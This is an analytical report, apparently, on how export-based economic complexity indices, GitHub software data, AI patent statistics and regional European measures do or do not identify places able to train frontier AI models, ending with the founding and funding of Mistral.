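| More capable (r = 0.9) | output 0.98, RCA 0.90 | output 0.92, RCA 1.14 |
| Less capable (r = 0.3) | output 0.86, RCA 1.15 | output 0.44, RCA 0.80 |

The more capable country makes more of both goods, but it specialises only in the demanding one. Hidalgo and Stojkoski prove that with one capability, the RCA is at least 1 exactly when

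(r_c − average r) × (q_p − average q) ≥ 0

Countries with above-average capability therefore specialise in demanding products, and the others in simple ones. In the paper's symmetric cases, the second eigenvector gives the more capable countries a positive score and the rest an equally large negative one. The ECI thus identifies the more capable countries without direct data on capabilities.

The results for more than one capability come from simulations. With 100 countries, 1,000 products and 10 capabilities, the ECI ranked the countries perfectly by r. Diversity did not, because it peaked at an r of about 0.8. The most capable countries specialise in fewer products, since simple goods make up a smaller share of their output. This fits the high scores of small, somewhat specialised economies such as Singapore and Switzerland. Hidalgo acknowledges that his group's earlier attempts at a theory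 made the simple mistake of applying the capability model directly to the table of ones and zeros, which skips the RCA step.

The derivation shows that the ECI would measure capabilities if the world worked like the model, but it does not show that the world works that way. It also shows that the method fails completely if, for example, one country is three times as productive as another in every product. Their export shares are then identical and every RCA is 1, so the ECI cannot detect that one country is better at everything, including AI.

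### Why many requirements leave few capable places

If a product requires every capability, each q is 1 and the formula reduces to multiplying the r values together. If a country has each of 20 required capabilities with an independent probability of 0.9, its probability of having all 20 is 0.9^20, or 12%. With 40 capabilities, it is 1.5%. Out of 200 such countries, about 24 could make the product that requires 20 capabilities, and about 3 could make the one that requires 40. This might explain why there are so few frontier developers, since the inputs to training are strong complements.

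The numbers are invented, however, and the result depends heavily on them. For 20 capabilities, a probability of 0.8 gives 1.2% and a probability of 0.95 gives 36%. Nobody has counted the capabilities that frontier AI requires or measured how common each one is. The assumption that each place must hold every capability independently is also doubtful, and relaxing it changes the result a lot:

| Assumption | Share of places with all 20 | Share with all 40 |
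|---|---|---|
| Independent, probability 0.9 each | 12% | 1.5% |
| Any place can buy half of the capabilities | 35% | 12% |
| Hiring raises each probability to 0.99 | 82% | 67% |
| 80% of places have everything; the rest have each capability with probability 0.5 | 80% | 80% |

In the last row, the average probability is still 0.9, but the capabilities are strongly correlated. Some correlation is realistic, because a country with good universities often also has reliable electricity and deep capital markets. Hidalgo and Stojkoski infer from trade patterns that export capabilities are correlated across countries.

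The ECI depends on this correlation. In the simulations, each capability level was a mix of a country-wide baseline and a random number. The ECI still tracked a country's average capability when the mix was 60% random, but no longer did at about 65%. The 12% estimate, however, assumes that capabilities are independent. In that case, few places have all of them, but the ECI cannot identify those places. If capabilities are correlated enough for the ECI to work, the 12% estimate is too low.

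A newcomer can also rent chips or download a published design instead of developing its own, which weakens the estimate. But purchases depend on a willing seller. If one government can block several purchases, a place that seemed to have ten capabilities may lose them all at once.

Hiring has a larger effect because people bring several skills at once, and a team that has trained a large model brings even more. People also take know-how with them when they leave. Juhász and colleagues found that Russia lost its specialisation in several kinds of software between 2020 and 2023. They think this is probably because many developers emigrated after the invasion of Ukraine.

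The model also uses the country as its unit, but companies train most frontier AI systems. A country may have all 20 capabilities spread across 20 organisations that have never worked together, and it could then make the product only if someone assembled them. In that case, counting countries would overstate the number of places ready to make the product.

### What the index predicts and what critics dispute

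The ECI's reputation rests mainly on its association with economic growth. *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity* reported that complexity is correlated with income, and that countries whose complexity is high for their income tend to grow faster in later years. According to the OEC, later research found that, at the same level of income, one standard deviation more complexity is associated with an increase in annualised growth of 4% to 7%. One standard deviation is a very large difference between countries. Hidalgo also helped create the OEC, so it is not an independent source.

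*Complexity*, an overview from Harvard's Growth Lab (Chacua and Hartog, 2026), gives China, Vietnam and Poland as further examples. All three had high complexity for their income in the early 2000s and grew strongly afterwards. The overview also reports that the ECI often predicts growth better than education or institutional quality does. The examples are successes picked in hindsight, so the regressions are stronger evidence.

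One objection to the RCA cut-off is that it ignores an RCA of 0.99 but counts one of 1.01 in full, so a single large shipment can change the result for a small exporter. To limit this, OEC normally leaves out countries that exported less than $4.5 billion over three years or have fewer than 2 million people. Juhász and colleagues also tried other cut-offs for their software version, and their main results held. This is more reassuring about averages over many countries than about any particular country's rank, which is what matters when looking for potential AI developers.

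Critics have also questioned the averaging. In 2012, Tacchella and colleagues proposed a rival measure called Fitness, in which the weakest exporters of a product limit how complex it can be:

Fitness_c = sum over p of (M_cp × Q_p)

Q_p = 1 / [sum over c of (M_cp / Fitness_c)]

Q_p is the product's complexity, and both sets of scores are rescaled after every round. Suppose the Fitness scores in the four-country example start at 4, 3, 2 and 1. Good 4, which only A makes, gets a complexity of 4. Good 1, which everyone makes, gets 1 / (1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) = 0.48, which is lower than its weakest maker's score. Simple averaging would give good 1 a score of 2.5.

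This difference could matter for computer servers. If a country exports servers that it only assembles from imported parts, averaging still gives it credit for a product that advanced economies also make. Under Fitness, that country's exports would sharply lower the complexity score of servers for every exporter. *Economic Complexity Unfolded* (2017) considers both methods effective at ranking countries, and Hidalgo and Stojkoski reply that the rival indices tend to correlate strongly with the ECI. The choice of data probably matters more than the choice of index.

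The evidence that economic complexity raises income and growth is weaker than the evidence that it correlates with them. A complex economy may grow because of its capabilities, or good government may produce both the complexity and the growth. Juhász and colleagues describe their income regressions as controlled correlation tests. They got similar results with instrumental variables, a technique that estimates the effect of complexity using a factor assumed to affect income only through complexity. Data cannot fully confirm that assumption. A stable correlation would be enough to predict which countries will develop frontier AI, but a government that tried to gain a frontier developer by raising its ECI would need the causal claim to be true.

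Chacua and Hartog recommend using the index to narrow down the industries a country might enter, but say it should not be the sole basis for policy. They also acknowledge an ongoing debate about whether relying too much on relatedness locks countries into what they already do.

Economic complexity also changes too slowly to track frontier AI, where a few months separate leaders from followers. An index that barely changes in four years could at best describe the background conditions. Juhász and colleagues found that neither their software index nor the trade ECI significantly predicted growth between 2020 and 2023. They had expected this, both because complexity changes slowly and because the recovery from the pandemic dominated those years.

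### The export ranking and the countries with frontier developers

Customs officers record chips and servers that cross a border, but not chatbot subscriptions or downloaded models. Juhász and colleagues explain that data on services trade are no substitute, because categories such as "computer and information services" do not separate basic outsourcing from advanced software. Foreign subsidiaries also make it harder to tell where the work was done.

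The export data are thus much better for finding countries that make AI hardware. Semiconductor and electronics machinery had the second-highest complexity of 1,229 products in 2024, according to Chacua and Hartog. Their five highest-ranked countries were Japan (1.69), Switzerland (1.58), Taiwan (1.57), South Korea (1.56) and Singapore (1.45). The high ranks of Taiwan and South Korea fit their central place in the AI chip supply chain.

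The ECI's ranking is a poor match for where AI developers are based. The six developers known to have scored 40 or more on Artificial Analysis' index in September 2026 were all American or Chinese, and neither country is in the ECI's top five. The match is only slightly better with the much lower bar of producing a notable model, since South Korea is the only one of the top five in Stanford HAI's country list for 2025.

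Part of the explanation is that the RCA formula is designed to remove the effect of size, while frontier training depends on size. South Korea produced 5 notable models in 2025, about 5% of the world total, with less than 2% of world output. An RCA-style ratio of the two shares is more than 2.6. The United States had about 53% of the models and roughly a quarter of world output, for a ratio of about 2. By this measure South Korea is more specialised in AI than the United States, which may well be true, but the ratio is a poor guide to who can pay for the largest training runs.

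A defender of the ECI could answer that it measures potential. China's complexity was high for its income before that potential showed in its growth, and Japan or Switzerland might likewise have know-how for AI that no company has yet assembled. The comparison with existing developers cannot rule this out. But the claim can't be tested unless the defender gives a date by which these countries should have a frontier developer.

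### Complexity and preparedness for AI

In *Beyond the AI Divide*, the World Bank economist Mandon (2025) used a different measure of AI and found that complexity matched it much more closely. The measure was the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, which scores 174 countries from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to digital infrastructure, human capital and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Mandon combined the trade ECI with a version based on research papers and compared the result with the preparedness scores of 125 countries. Complexity accounted for 79% of the variation in preparedness, or 70% when he weighted countries by population.

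These figures probably overstate what complexity adds. Richer countries tend to score higher on both measures, and Mandon's equation does not control for income. The two measures also overlap, because the preparedness index includes research spending and openness to trade. Among 69 middle-income countries, complexity accounted for only 45% of the variation, which Mandon attributes to differences in policy. But it accounted for 70% among 43 low-income and lower-middle-income countries, so narrowing the income range does not always weaken the relationship.

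The main difficulty is that the preparedness index, as Mandon states, covers readiness to adopt AI, not leadership in inventing it, which he says China and the United States dominate. Singapore ranked first in 2023. The United States scored about as well as its complexity predicted, so it is not on his list of ten high-income overperformers, which includes New Zealand and Norway. China did better than predicted for a middle-income country, but so did Albania and Kazakhstan. Mandon adds that the index may underrate China because it marks countries down for trade barriers, which need not prevent innovation at home.

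Economic complexity may therefore be a good guide to where companies and governments will be able to use AI, which could be useful to a regulator interested in deployment. It is of little help in identifying which countries could train a frontier model.

### Software know-how from GitHub

One way to fill the gaps in customs data is to apply the same formulas to software. Juhász and colleagues did this with data from GitHub, the largest platform for open-source code. They located developers by IP address and counted how many in each of 163 countries uploaded code in each of 150 programming languages from 2020 to 2023.

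Programmers usually combine several languages in one project, so the researchers grouped languages that often appear together. They gave each language in a project with n languages a weight of 1/n, which kept projects with many languages from dominating. This produced 59 bundles, such as one for web pages and one for data science. A country's RCA in a bundle is the bundle's share of the country's developers divided by its share of developers worldwide. The remaining steps are the same as for exports.

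The trade ECI accounts for about 58% of the variation in the software index across countries, but a country can score very differently on the two. On a scale from −1 to 1, Russia scored 0.11 for trade and 0.87 for software, since it exports mostly natural resources but has many skilled programmers. In a comparison of 93 countries, the trade ECI, population and natural resources together explained 69% of the variation in income per person, and adding the software index raised this to 75%.

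The improvement is limited for frontier AI. Russia scores high but is not on Stanford HAI's list of countries with notable models in 2025. The bundles are also too broad. The data science bundle contains Python and Jupyter Notebook, which might be used by a student doing homework or a laboratory running experiments on thousands of chips. Because the index counts people who upload code, a small team with rare experience of large training runs hardly affects its country's score.

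The index also leaves out private code, which Juhász and colleagues list among its main limitations. This gap is serious for AI because most developers of notable models keep their training code private. The researchers suggest that future work use more detailed data on individual projects, which might distinguish a team that trains large models from a class of students, but only if the team publishes its code.

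## AI patents: which countries look capable

Patents reflect AI know-how more directly than customs records or public code do. To get a patent, a company has to describe its invention publicly, even if it keeps the rest of its work private. Each patent also carries codes for the technologies it involves, so researchers can calculate comparative advantage and relatedness for inventions instead of exports. One study does this for four leading countries from 1974 to 2018, and another does it for the whole world from 2010 to 2023.

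### Four countries on a map of technologies

In *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence*, Leusin, Jindra and Hain (2021) found that inventors in the United States, Japan, South Korea and China accounted for more than 92% of AI priority filings. A priority filing is the first application for an invention, so an invention protected in five countries counts once. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for 36 terms, such as "neural network" and "expert system", and found 42,971 AI filings among about 30 million. They assigned each filing to the country where its inventors lived, because the owner's address shows who holds the rights rather than where the knowledge arose.

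The study's map, or technology space, is a network of 35 fields. Two fields are related if they appear in the same patents more often than chance would predict. Suppose 10% of patents involve one field and 20% involve another. By chance, 2% would involve both, so if 6% do, the fields appear together three times as often as expected. The *Methodological Appendix* to a later version of the study, published in 2025, lists scores for every pair of fields. Computer technology scores 0.117 with control systems but only 0.002 with organic fine chemistry.

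Leusin and colleagues place AI on the map by treating all AI patents as the output of one imaginary country and calculating its revealed comparative advantage (RCA) in each field. This country specialised in seven fields in at least one of the three 15-year periods. It specialised in four of them in all three periods: computer technology, control, measurement, and IT methods for management. The researchers call these four fields AI's technological core.

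Japan, the United States, South Korea and China took different routes towards this core. In 1974–1988, Japan specialised in all four core fields and the United States in none. The United States then moved into three of them, while Japan shifted towards mechanical engineering. South Korea and China both started mainly in chemistry, far from AI on the map. South Korea reached the AI fields in the second period but later lost its specialisation in computer technology, and China moved more slowly. The study is inconsistent about Japan's final position. In one passage, Japan specialises in computer technology in the last period, and in another it has no specialisation in the core.

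Leusin and colleagues looked for path dependence, in which a country's earlier capabilities shape what it does next, by comparing two kinds of specialisation in the ten patent subclasses most common in AI. General specialisation is based on all of a country's patents, and AI specialisation on only its AI patents. For example, if 30% of a country's AI patents concern speech, compared with 20% of AI patents worldwide, its AI specialisation score for speech is 1.5. Countries with an AI specialisation in a subclass usually had a general one too. AI specialisations without this base were rare and tended to disappear by the next period. China, for example, soon lost the ones it had gained in speech and medical technology. Only South Korea's specialisation in speech analysis lasted.

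But some overlap would occur by chance. In 1974–1988, according to the *Methodological Appendix*, Japan had a general specialisation in 17 of the 35 fields and an AI specialisation in 16. If the two were unrelated, about 8 fields would have both (16 × 17 / 35). Japan had 10, only slightly more. The later version of the study therefore adds permutation tests, which shuffle the data many times to estimate how much overlap would occur by chance. Leusin and colleagues also acknowledge that their methods cannot establish causes and that four countries are too few to generalise from.

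China is the most important exception to path dependence. It had very few of the related skills before or after it entered the field in the late 1980s, and it started with simpler technologies at the edge of AI that were closer to its existing work. Leusin and colleagues conclude that latecomers have several possible entry points. A forecast based on relatedness could also have been badly wrong. In their data for 1974–1988, Japan's RCA in computer technology was 1.37, compared with 0.95 for South Korea, 0.60 for the United States and 0.53 for China. Anyone using these scores to predict the leaders of 2026 would have ranked Japan first of the four and the actual leaders, the United States and China, last.

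The results on complexity are harder to interpret. For each country, the study averages how many countries specialise in the same fields, and it treats a higher average as greater complexity. In the trade version of the method, a product that many countries make is usually simple, so a higher average would suggest lower complexity. This may explain the odd finding that Japan, then specialised in every core field of AI, was the least complex of the four countries in 1974–1988. The relatedness results, which do not depend on how that average is interpreted, show that the United States and Japan combined more closely related fields over time, while China and South Korea spread into a wider variety.

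### Patent counts since 2010

*Owning the Intelligence* (Santarlasci, Rungi and colleagues, 2025) covers AI patents granted by patent offices around the world between 2010 and 2023. The study starts from a dataset that the AI Index team at Stanford HAI built with keywords and classification codes, then links each patent to the company or university that applied for it and to any parent company. It assigns patents to countries by where the applicant is based, whereas Leusin and colleagues use the inventors' countries.

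| Applicant's country | AI patents | All patents | AI share | RCA in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 220,463 | 14,653,708 | 1.5% | 0.47 |
| United States | 80,371 | 933,528 | 8.6% | 5.15 |
| South Korea | 38,054 | 965,745 | 3.9% | 2.09 |
| Japan | 36,436 | 2,112,676 | 1.7% | 0.86 |
| European Union | 16,689 | 973,110 | 1.7% | 0.86 |
| Israel | 1,609 | 20,579 | 7.8% | 3.97 |
| Ireland | 1,186 | 13,311 | 8.9% | 4.52 |

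China's lead has since grown. Stanford HAI counts 131,121 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, 8.2% more than in 2023. China had 74.2% of them, the United States 12.1% and Europe 3%. In 2015, the American share was 42.8%. These figures come from the same team that supplied the data for *Owning the Intelligence*, so they update its counts without independently confirming them.

Patent counts are a poor guide to which countries can build frontier models. China has about six times as many AI patents as the United States, but American developers produced more notable models in 2025. The EU has more organisations that hold AI patents than Japan does (2,693 against 2,092) but fewer patents, and Germany alone accounts for 42% of the EU total.

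### Why Ireland looks more specialised than China

The RCA scores in the table rank the countries very differently from the patent counts. By RCA, Israel and Ireland specialise in AI, while China, Japan and the EU do not. China has 186 times as many AI patents as Ireland, but its RCA is about a tenth of Ireland's.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose 10% of the world's patents are in AI. A large country has 2,500 patents, 200 of them in AI, and a small country has 20 patents, 3 of them in AI:

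large country: (200 / 2,500) / 0.10 = 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.8

small country: (3 / 20) / 0.10 = 0.15 / 0.10 = 1.5

Only the small country counts as specialised in AI, although the large one has 67 times as many AI patents. Neither score would change if both countries doubled all their patents, so RCA can't show which countries have the scale to develop a frontier model.

The United States has the highest RCA in the study, despite its size, because AI makes up an unusually large share of its patents. China's score is low because it patents so much in other fields. Santarlasci and colleagues warn that a low RCA does not imply a lack of technological capacity, and for frontier AI this warning matters more than the ranking.

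The scores are also less reliable than they look because they depend on the benchmark. They seem to compare each country with the rest of the world instead of with a world total that includes it. Under the formula printed in the study, China would score about 0.75 and the United States about 4.3, so neither would cross 1. The benchmark matters more for other countries. AI made up about 2% of all patents worldwide but about 3.2% outside China, because China's millions of other patents pull down the average. Measured against the world without China, the United Kingdom, Sweden, the Netherlands and Taiwan would all fall from above 1 to below it.

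Small totals also distort the scores. Liberia scores 3.19, well above South Korea, with seven AI patents, all held by one company. Myanmar scores 2.2 in the same way. Even Ireland's high score depends largely on the consulting company Accenture, which the study lists as Irish because of its legal home. Accenture holds 616 AI patents, about half of Ireland's total. Without them, Ireland's score would fall by about half, to roughly 2.3, which would still count as specialised.

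### Who cites whom

Economists often use forward citations, the references a patent receives from later patents, as a rough sign of influence. The United States leads clearly by this measure. Its AI patents received 1,147,971 citations, or 47% of the total, while China's received 27% and Japan's 9%. The average American patent family (all the filings for one invention) had 18 citations, compared with 9 for Japan, 6 for South Korea and 5 for China.

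Santarlasci and colleagues also measured how long patents wait for their first citation. They used a survival curve, which shows the share still uncited after each month and accounts for recent patents having had less time to be cited. By the end of the curve, about 15% of American patents remained uncited, compared with 37% of Chinese and 40% of South Korean ones. European patents gained their first citation faster than Japanese ones, which the researchers take as a sign that European patents are good quality, though few.

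Research has found that common indicators of patent quality often give conflicting results about which patents are good. China's average quality score is probably low in part because so many of its patents are recent. Patents also tend to cite others from the same country, so a country with many patents collects many citations from its own applicants. About 91% of the citations to Chinese AI patents came from other Chinese patents, compared with 66% for American ones.

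Citations between countries therefore say more about influence than the totals do. The next table shows where patents from each place direct their citations, as a share of their citations to these five places:

| Citing patents from | To their own country or the EU | To the United States | To China |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | – | 3% |
| China | 73% | 17% | – |
| Japan | 51% | 34% | 4% |
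| South Korea | 44% | 34% | 5% |
| European Union | 21% | 59% | 5% |

Chinese patents cited American AI patents 137,950 times, and American patents cited Chinese ones 26,331 times. Stanford HAI describes the reverse, saying that American filings often cite Chinese patents and Chinese filings rarely cite American ones. The totals support the first version. If the direction were reversed, Chinese patents would have received more than 800,000 citations from these five places alone, but the study's worldwide total for them is only 651,202.

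The EU stands out because its patents cite American work almost three times as often as other EU work. Santarlasci and colleagues see this as a sign that Europe adopts and adapts technology that others develop. The EU also has few AI patents of its own to cite, which could more simply explain part of the pattern.

### Similar portfolios and the gravity model

Technological proximity measures how far two countries' AI patents cover the same classes of technology. For each class, the researchers take the smaller of the two countries' shares, then add these up:

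proximity(i, j) = sum over k of min(p_ik, p_jk)

Here p_ik is the share of country i's AI patent classes that fall in class k. Suppose country A has 60% in computing and 40% in vehicles, and country B has 70% in computing, 10% in vehicles and 20% in medicine. Their proximity is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7.

The average similarity score for all pairs of countries is 0.34, but the United States and China score 0.78. All the top 20 countries score above 0.6 with both, and most are closer to the United States. The EU as a whole scores about 0.8 with the United States and 0.7 with China. Santarlasci and colleagues conclude that the two leaders define a common technological core and that Europe does not form a separate pole.

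The measure can't establish that countries with similar portfolios have similar abilities, because it uses shares and, like RCA, ignores scale. According to Stanford HAI, Australia's AI patents overlap by nearly 80% with those of both leaders, but Australian applicants received 686 AI patents from 2010 to 2023, fewer than 1 for every 100 American ones. Low scores are sometimes more informative. Denmark's AI patents overlap by only 52% with those of the United States because they concentrate on energy and wind power, which shows where the country applies AI.

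The gravity model asks what explains the flow of citations between countries. Economists developed it for trade, which tends to grow with the size of two economies and shrink with the distance between them. Santarlasci and colleagues replace trade with citations and add each country's AI patents as another kind of size:

expected citations from i to j = exp(a + b1 × ln(AI patents of i) + b2 × ln(AI patents of j) + b3 × proximity of i and j + other factors)

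The other factors include distance, language, income, research spending and trade agreements. In the model without AI patents and proximity, 1% more distance goes with about 0.73% fewer citations, compared with 0.08% once they are added. In the fuller model, doubling the citing country's AI patents goes with about 73% more citations, and doubling the cited country's goes with about 56% more. A shared official language still goes with more citations, but research spending no longer has a clear effect. Correcting for the many pairs of countries that never cite each other gives similar results.

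The researchers interpret this as evidence that technological capability matters more than geography. That is plausible, but part of the result follows almost automatically from the number of patents. A country with more patents has more documents that can cite and be cited, even if its inventors are no better. The model therefore describes where published knowledge travels, and is much weaker evidence about which countries are capable.

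Santarlasci and colleagues also find that shared EU membership has no statistically significant effect on citations, which they take as a sign of persistent fragmentation. But the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from about 65% fewer citations between EU members to about 40% more, so the effect could be substantial in either direction.

### How little patents reveal about frontier know-how

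Few of the organisations with the most AI patents also build leading models. IBM had by far the most AI patents in 2010–2023, with 9,138, followed by Tencent, Baidu, Samsung and Google. The top 20 also include Zhejiang University, China's State Grid and Mitsubishi Electric. Of these 20, only Google, Baidu and Tsinghua University are also among the 20 organisations that Stanford HAI lists for notable models in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are not among the top patent holders. Universities and other education bodies hold 18% of AI patents, whereas industry alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models.

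Secrecy probably explains part of this gap. A patent gives its owner legal protection but requires publication, so developers have good reason not to patent a training method that rivals could not otherwise discover. Developers that publish their methods freely may not patent them either. Leusin and colleagues name unpatented software, especially open-source software, as a limitation of their study. Patents also leave out much know-how, such as an engineer's sense of how far to rewind a failing training run.

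Patents are also slow to appear. The *AI Index Report 2026* has patent data only up to 2024, and a patent granted that year describes earlier work. Most AI patents then take two to three years to receive their first citation. Companies founded in 2023 could therefore have trained several generations of models before their inventions appeared in these data.

Patent counts also depend on what is treated as an AI patent. The 36 search terms that Leusin and colleagues used include "fuzzy logic" and "expert system", which belong to older kinds of AI, but not "language model" or "transformer", the design behind today's chatbots. A patent on training language models would count only if its title or abstract also contained one of the listed terms. The researchers defend keywords as better than relying on a single patent class, but admit that the choice is subjective. The AI Index dataset is broader,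 but it mixes patents on developing AI with patents on using it. Stanford HAI's examples include a headset display and a system that maps the likely path and severity of hazards. Car makers hold 16% of the AI patents from manufacturing. Such patents are not evidence that their owners could train a frontier model.

Incentives to file patents also differ between countries. If a university rewards staff for each patent, or a company needs a large portfolio to defend itself in court, the number of patents can rise without any new know-how. Santarlasci and colleagues suggest that strategic patenting and small, incremental inventions may help explain why Chinese patents have few citations relative to their number. They do not measure these incentives, so how much of China's lead comes from them remains unknown. Chinese developers also do well in counts of notable models and in test scores, which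 is a reason not to dismiss the lead entirely.

The country listed on a patent may not be the home of the company that controls it. Multinationals make up 23% of the companies with AI patents but hold 56% of the patents. Sorting patents by the parent company's country instead of the applicant's lowers China's total from 220,463 to 207,678 and raises that of the Cayman Islands from 1,753 to 11,862, probably because several large Chinese internet groups have holding companies there. Singapore's total falls from 907 to 346, so foreign parents may own much of what looks like local capability. The parent's country is often a better guide to who could direct a training project, but the Cayman Islands figures show that a parent's legal home can be just as misleading. Where the inventors live is more useful for finding know-how.

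### What patents can still support

Patents are better evidence of the breadth of a country's related skills than of its ability to lead in one narrow field. *Comparative Analysis of Technological Fitness and Coherence at different geographical scales* (Straccamore, Bruno and Tacchella, 2025) measures this breadth for 46 countries, 738 regions and 1,570 metropolitan areas, using patents from 1980 to 2014. It applies the Fitness formula to patents instead of exports and adds a second measure, Technological Coherence, for how closely a place's technologies fit together. The paper counts a technology only if it appears in a place's patents significantly more often than in 1,000 randomised versions of the data, rather than using an RCA cut-off. This should make a handful of patents, like Liberia's seven, less likely to be counted as a specialisation.

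They found that for countries, breadth goes with faster economic growth and close fit with slower growth, while for metropolitan areas, both go with faster growth. Growth is not the same as success in AI, and the data end before the first large language models. Still, the difference between countries and metropolitan areas is a reason not to apply results for one to the other. Training a frontier model requires many different skills, so a measure of breadth is probably a better starting point than the AI share of a country's patents.

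Patent citations can also show which way published knowledge flows between countries. They are reasonable evidence that European and Chinese inventors build on American work more than American inventors build on theirs. A government could use them to help judge how much its companies depend on research done elsewhere, but not to predict what would happen if access to unpublished methods, chips or staff were cut off, since citations record none of these.

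A lack of patents is weak evidence that a country lacks know-how. Applicants in the United Arab Emirates received only 27 AI patents in 2010–2023, and the country's RCA was 0.91, far below Qatar's 4.27 from 22 patents. Yet a team in Abu Dhabi trained the K2-Horizon models.

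## Europe: regional know-how and Mistral

Europe is a good place to test whether measures of know-how can identify potential frontier developers. Patent records often include inventors' addresses, so economists can assign inventions to regions such as Île-de-France (Paris and its surroundings) instead of whole countries. Mistral, which is closer to the frontier than any other European-owned developer of general-purpose models, is based in Paris. If the regional measures work, they should identify Paris and few other places.

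### Where European AI patents come from

Evgenidis, Fasianos and Papapanagiotou (2025), in *Can Public R&D Drive AI Innovation?*, used a text classifier to identify AI patents among those filed with the European Patent Office from 2003 to 2021. Three regions produced 31% of the AI patents in the EU and the United Kingdom: Île-de-France, Upper Bavaria (including Munich) and Stockholm. The top 10% of regions (close to thirty) produced about 75%.

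The researchers trained the classifier on about 1,000 AI patents that they had labelled by hand. About half concerned computer vision, 35% speech recognition and only 16% the processing of written language. The resulting map is probably a better guide to where companies improve cameras and voice controls than to where they could train a chatbot. The Regional Studies Association also finds that a few rich hubs produce Europe's "frontier AI knowledge", although workers use AI almost everywhere. But it measures that knowledge by patents, so "frontier" has a much looser meaning there than in counts of frontier models.

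Xiao and Boschma (2022), in *The emergence of artificial intelligence in European regions*, offer an explanation for this concentration. They studied patents from 233 regions between 1994 and 2017 to see how existing knowledge of information and communication technology (ICT) affects AI invention. ICT was a major source of knowledge for AI and became more important over time. A local ICT base was highly relevant to whether a region produced AI inventions, and it mattered more in regions that had only recently caught up.

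The result for latecomers suggests that a region with strong software or telecommunications companies can enter AI without a long history in the field. But inventing something in AI is a low bar, and the data end in 2017, the year Google researchers published the transformer design. The study is therefore evidence that there are many possible AI inventors, but not that most of them could train a large language model.

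### What local AI knowledge does for other inventions

D’Alessandro, Santarelli and Vivarelli (2026), in *The Interplay Between AI and Technological Relatedness in Shaping Regional Innovation*, asked a different question: does AI knowledge help a region to invent in other fields? They counted patents in 670 technology classes for 302 regions, in nine four-year periods from 1986 to 2021. They left AI patents out of these counts and used them only to measure each region's AI knowledge. Their main model explains the counts with the region's characteristics in the previous period:

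expected patents = exp(0.0240 × D + 0.206 × K − 0.00184 × D × K + other factors)

D is relatedness density, here the percentage of technologies related to a class that the region already specialises in. K is the logarithm of the region's accumulated AI patents, with older patents counting for less. Both are measured as differences from their averages. In a region with average AI knowledge, a density 10 percentage points higher is associated with about 27% more patents in the class. At average density, doubling the stock of AI patents is associated with about 15% more patents in other fields.

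The negative term means that relatedness matters less in regions with more AI knowledge. D'Alessandro and colleagues think AI may help inventors search further from what their region already does. If so, forecasts based on relatedness would become less reliable as AI spreads, and the effect was stronger after 2005 than before. But the effect is modest. In a region whose AI knowledge is one standard deviation above average, a density 10 points higher is still associated with about 23% more patents.

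The researchers do not claim that these relationships are causal. AI-rich regions might have better universities or more ambitious companies, which would raise patenting in every field. The results still held when the researchers controlled for research spending and high-tech employment, and when they dropped the 20 technology classes most common in AI. A bigger limitation for finding frontier developers is that the model explains patents outside AI, such as those for engines and medical devices. It could be right about those patents without helping to predict where the next AI developer will appear.

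### Integration as a measure of sovereignty

A region or country may have many AI skills that do not fit together. In *European Sovereignty in Artificial Intelligence*, Dibiaggio, Nesta and Vannuccini (2024) try to measure how well these skills fit together. They define technological sovereignty in AI as the ability to mobilise and combine domestic skills, from new methods to finished products. They sort 1.4 million AI patents from 1990 to 2021 into techniques (such as neural networks), functions (such as speech recognition) and applications (such as transport). One patent can belong to all three groups.

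The researchers first work out which techniques and functions each country specialises in, using a ratio much like revealed comparative advantage. They then treat a technique and a function as complementary, and give the pair a positive score, if the two appear in the same patents more often than chance would predict. They do the same for functions and applications. In simplified form, a country's integration in one application is:

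integration = sum over techniques of (c × share × s) + sum over functions of (c × share × s)

Here s is 1 if the country specialises in a technique or function and 0 otherwise, share is that technique's or function's share of patents, and c is the complementarity score of its link to the next stage. Suppose a country specialises in a technique with 30% of patents and a complementarity of 2 with image recognition. It also specialises in image recognition, which has 20% of patents and a complementarity of 3 with transport. The country's integration score in transport is 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.2. If the country lost its specialisation in image recognition, the score would fall to 0.6 or less.

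India has the highest average integration of the countries in the study. China reaches about 80% of India's level and the United States about 60%, while the EU is near the bottom. Italy does best in Europe, and France and Germany lower the EU's result.

This ranking is a poor guide to frontier development. South Korea comes last, yet it had the third-highest number of notable AI models in 2025 on Stanford HAI's list, which includes none from India. One reason may be that the measure depends on shares, so it ignores how much a country invents. Patents also miss much AI software because, as Dibiaggio and colleagues point out, inventors can patent it only as part of a physical device.

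Among individual applications, Europe scores 0.499 in transport, higher than the United States or China scores in any of its leading applications. But 0.494 of this comes from links between functions and applications, and only 0.005 from links between techniques and functions. European inventors are good at fitting AI into vehicles, which is a different skill from devising the underlying methods.

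Dibiaggio and colleagues also tested whether integration leads to more AI patents a year later. They found a statistically significant positive effect, which they call a major finding. But the model explained 19.7% of the variation over time within countries and applications both with and without integration. A country's existing stock of patents was a far better predictor.

### Papers from the periphery

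Research papers are another measure of European know-how. Among 781 small regions, Warsaw, Paris and Madrid published the most AI papers from 2015 to 2024. The regions that devoted the largest share of their research to AI were mostly in eastern Europe and Spain. Burgas in Bulgaria came first, with a share about ten times the European average, and Granada in Spain was fourth.

Specialisation had almost no correlation with how often other researchers cited the papers. Granada's AI papers received about two and a half times the average number of citations, while those from Burgas and several Polish regions received fewer than average. The Danish region of Fyn received more than four times the average, although AI made up a relatively small share of its research. A few highly cited papers can raise a small region's average, so Fyn's exact score is less reliable than the lack of a pattern across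 hundreds of regions. Specialisation is therefore a poor guide for a government trying to find leading AI researchers.

### How Mistral began and where it stands

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Mensch came from Google DeepMind, where he worked on Chinchilla, a project that studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training data. Lample and Lacroix came from Meta's Paris laboratory, where they helped build the first Llama model. American companies had therefore paid for all three to learn how to train large models.

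Investors put €105 million into Mistral within about two months of its founding, before it had released anything. In September 2025 the company raised another €1.7 billion, of which €1.3 billion came from ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. That round was very large for a European start-up, but it was less than a third of what Anthropic reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025.

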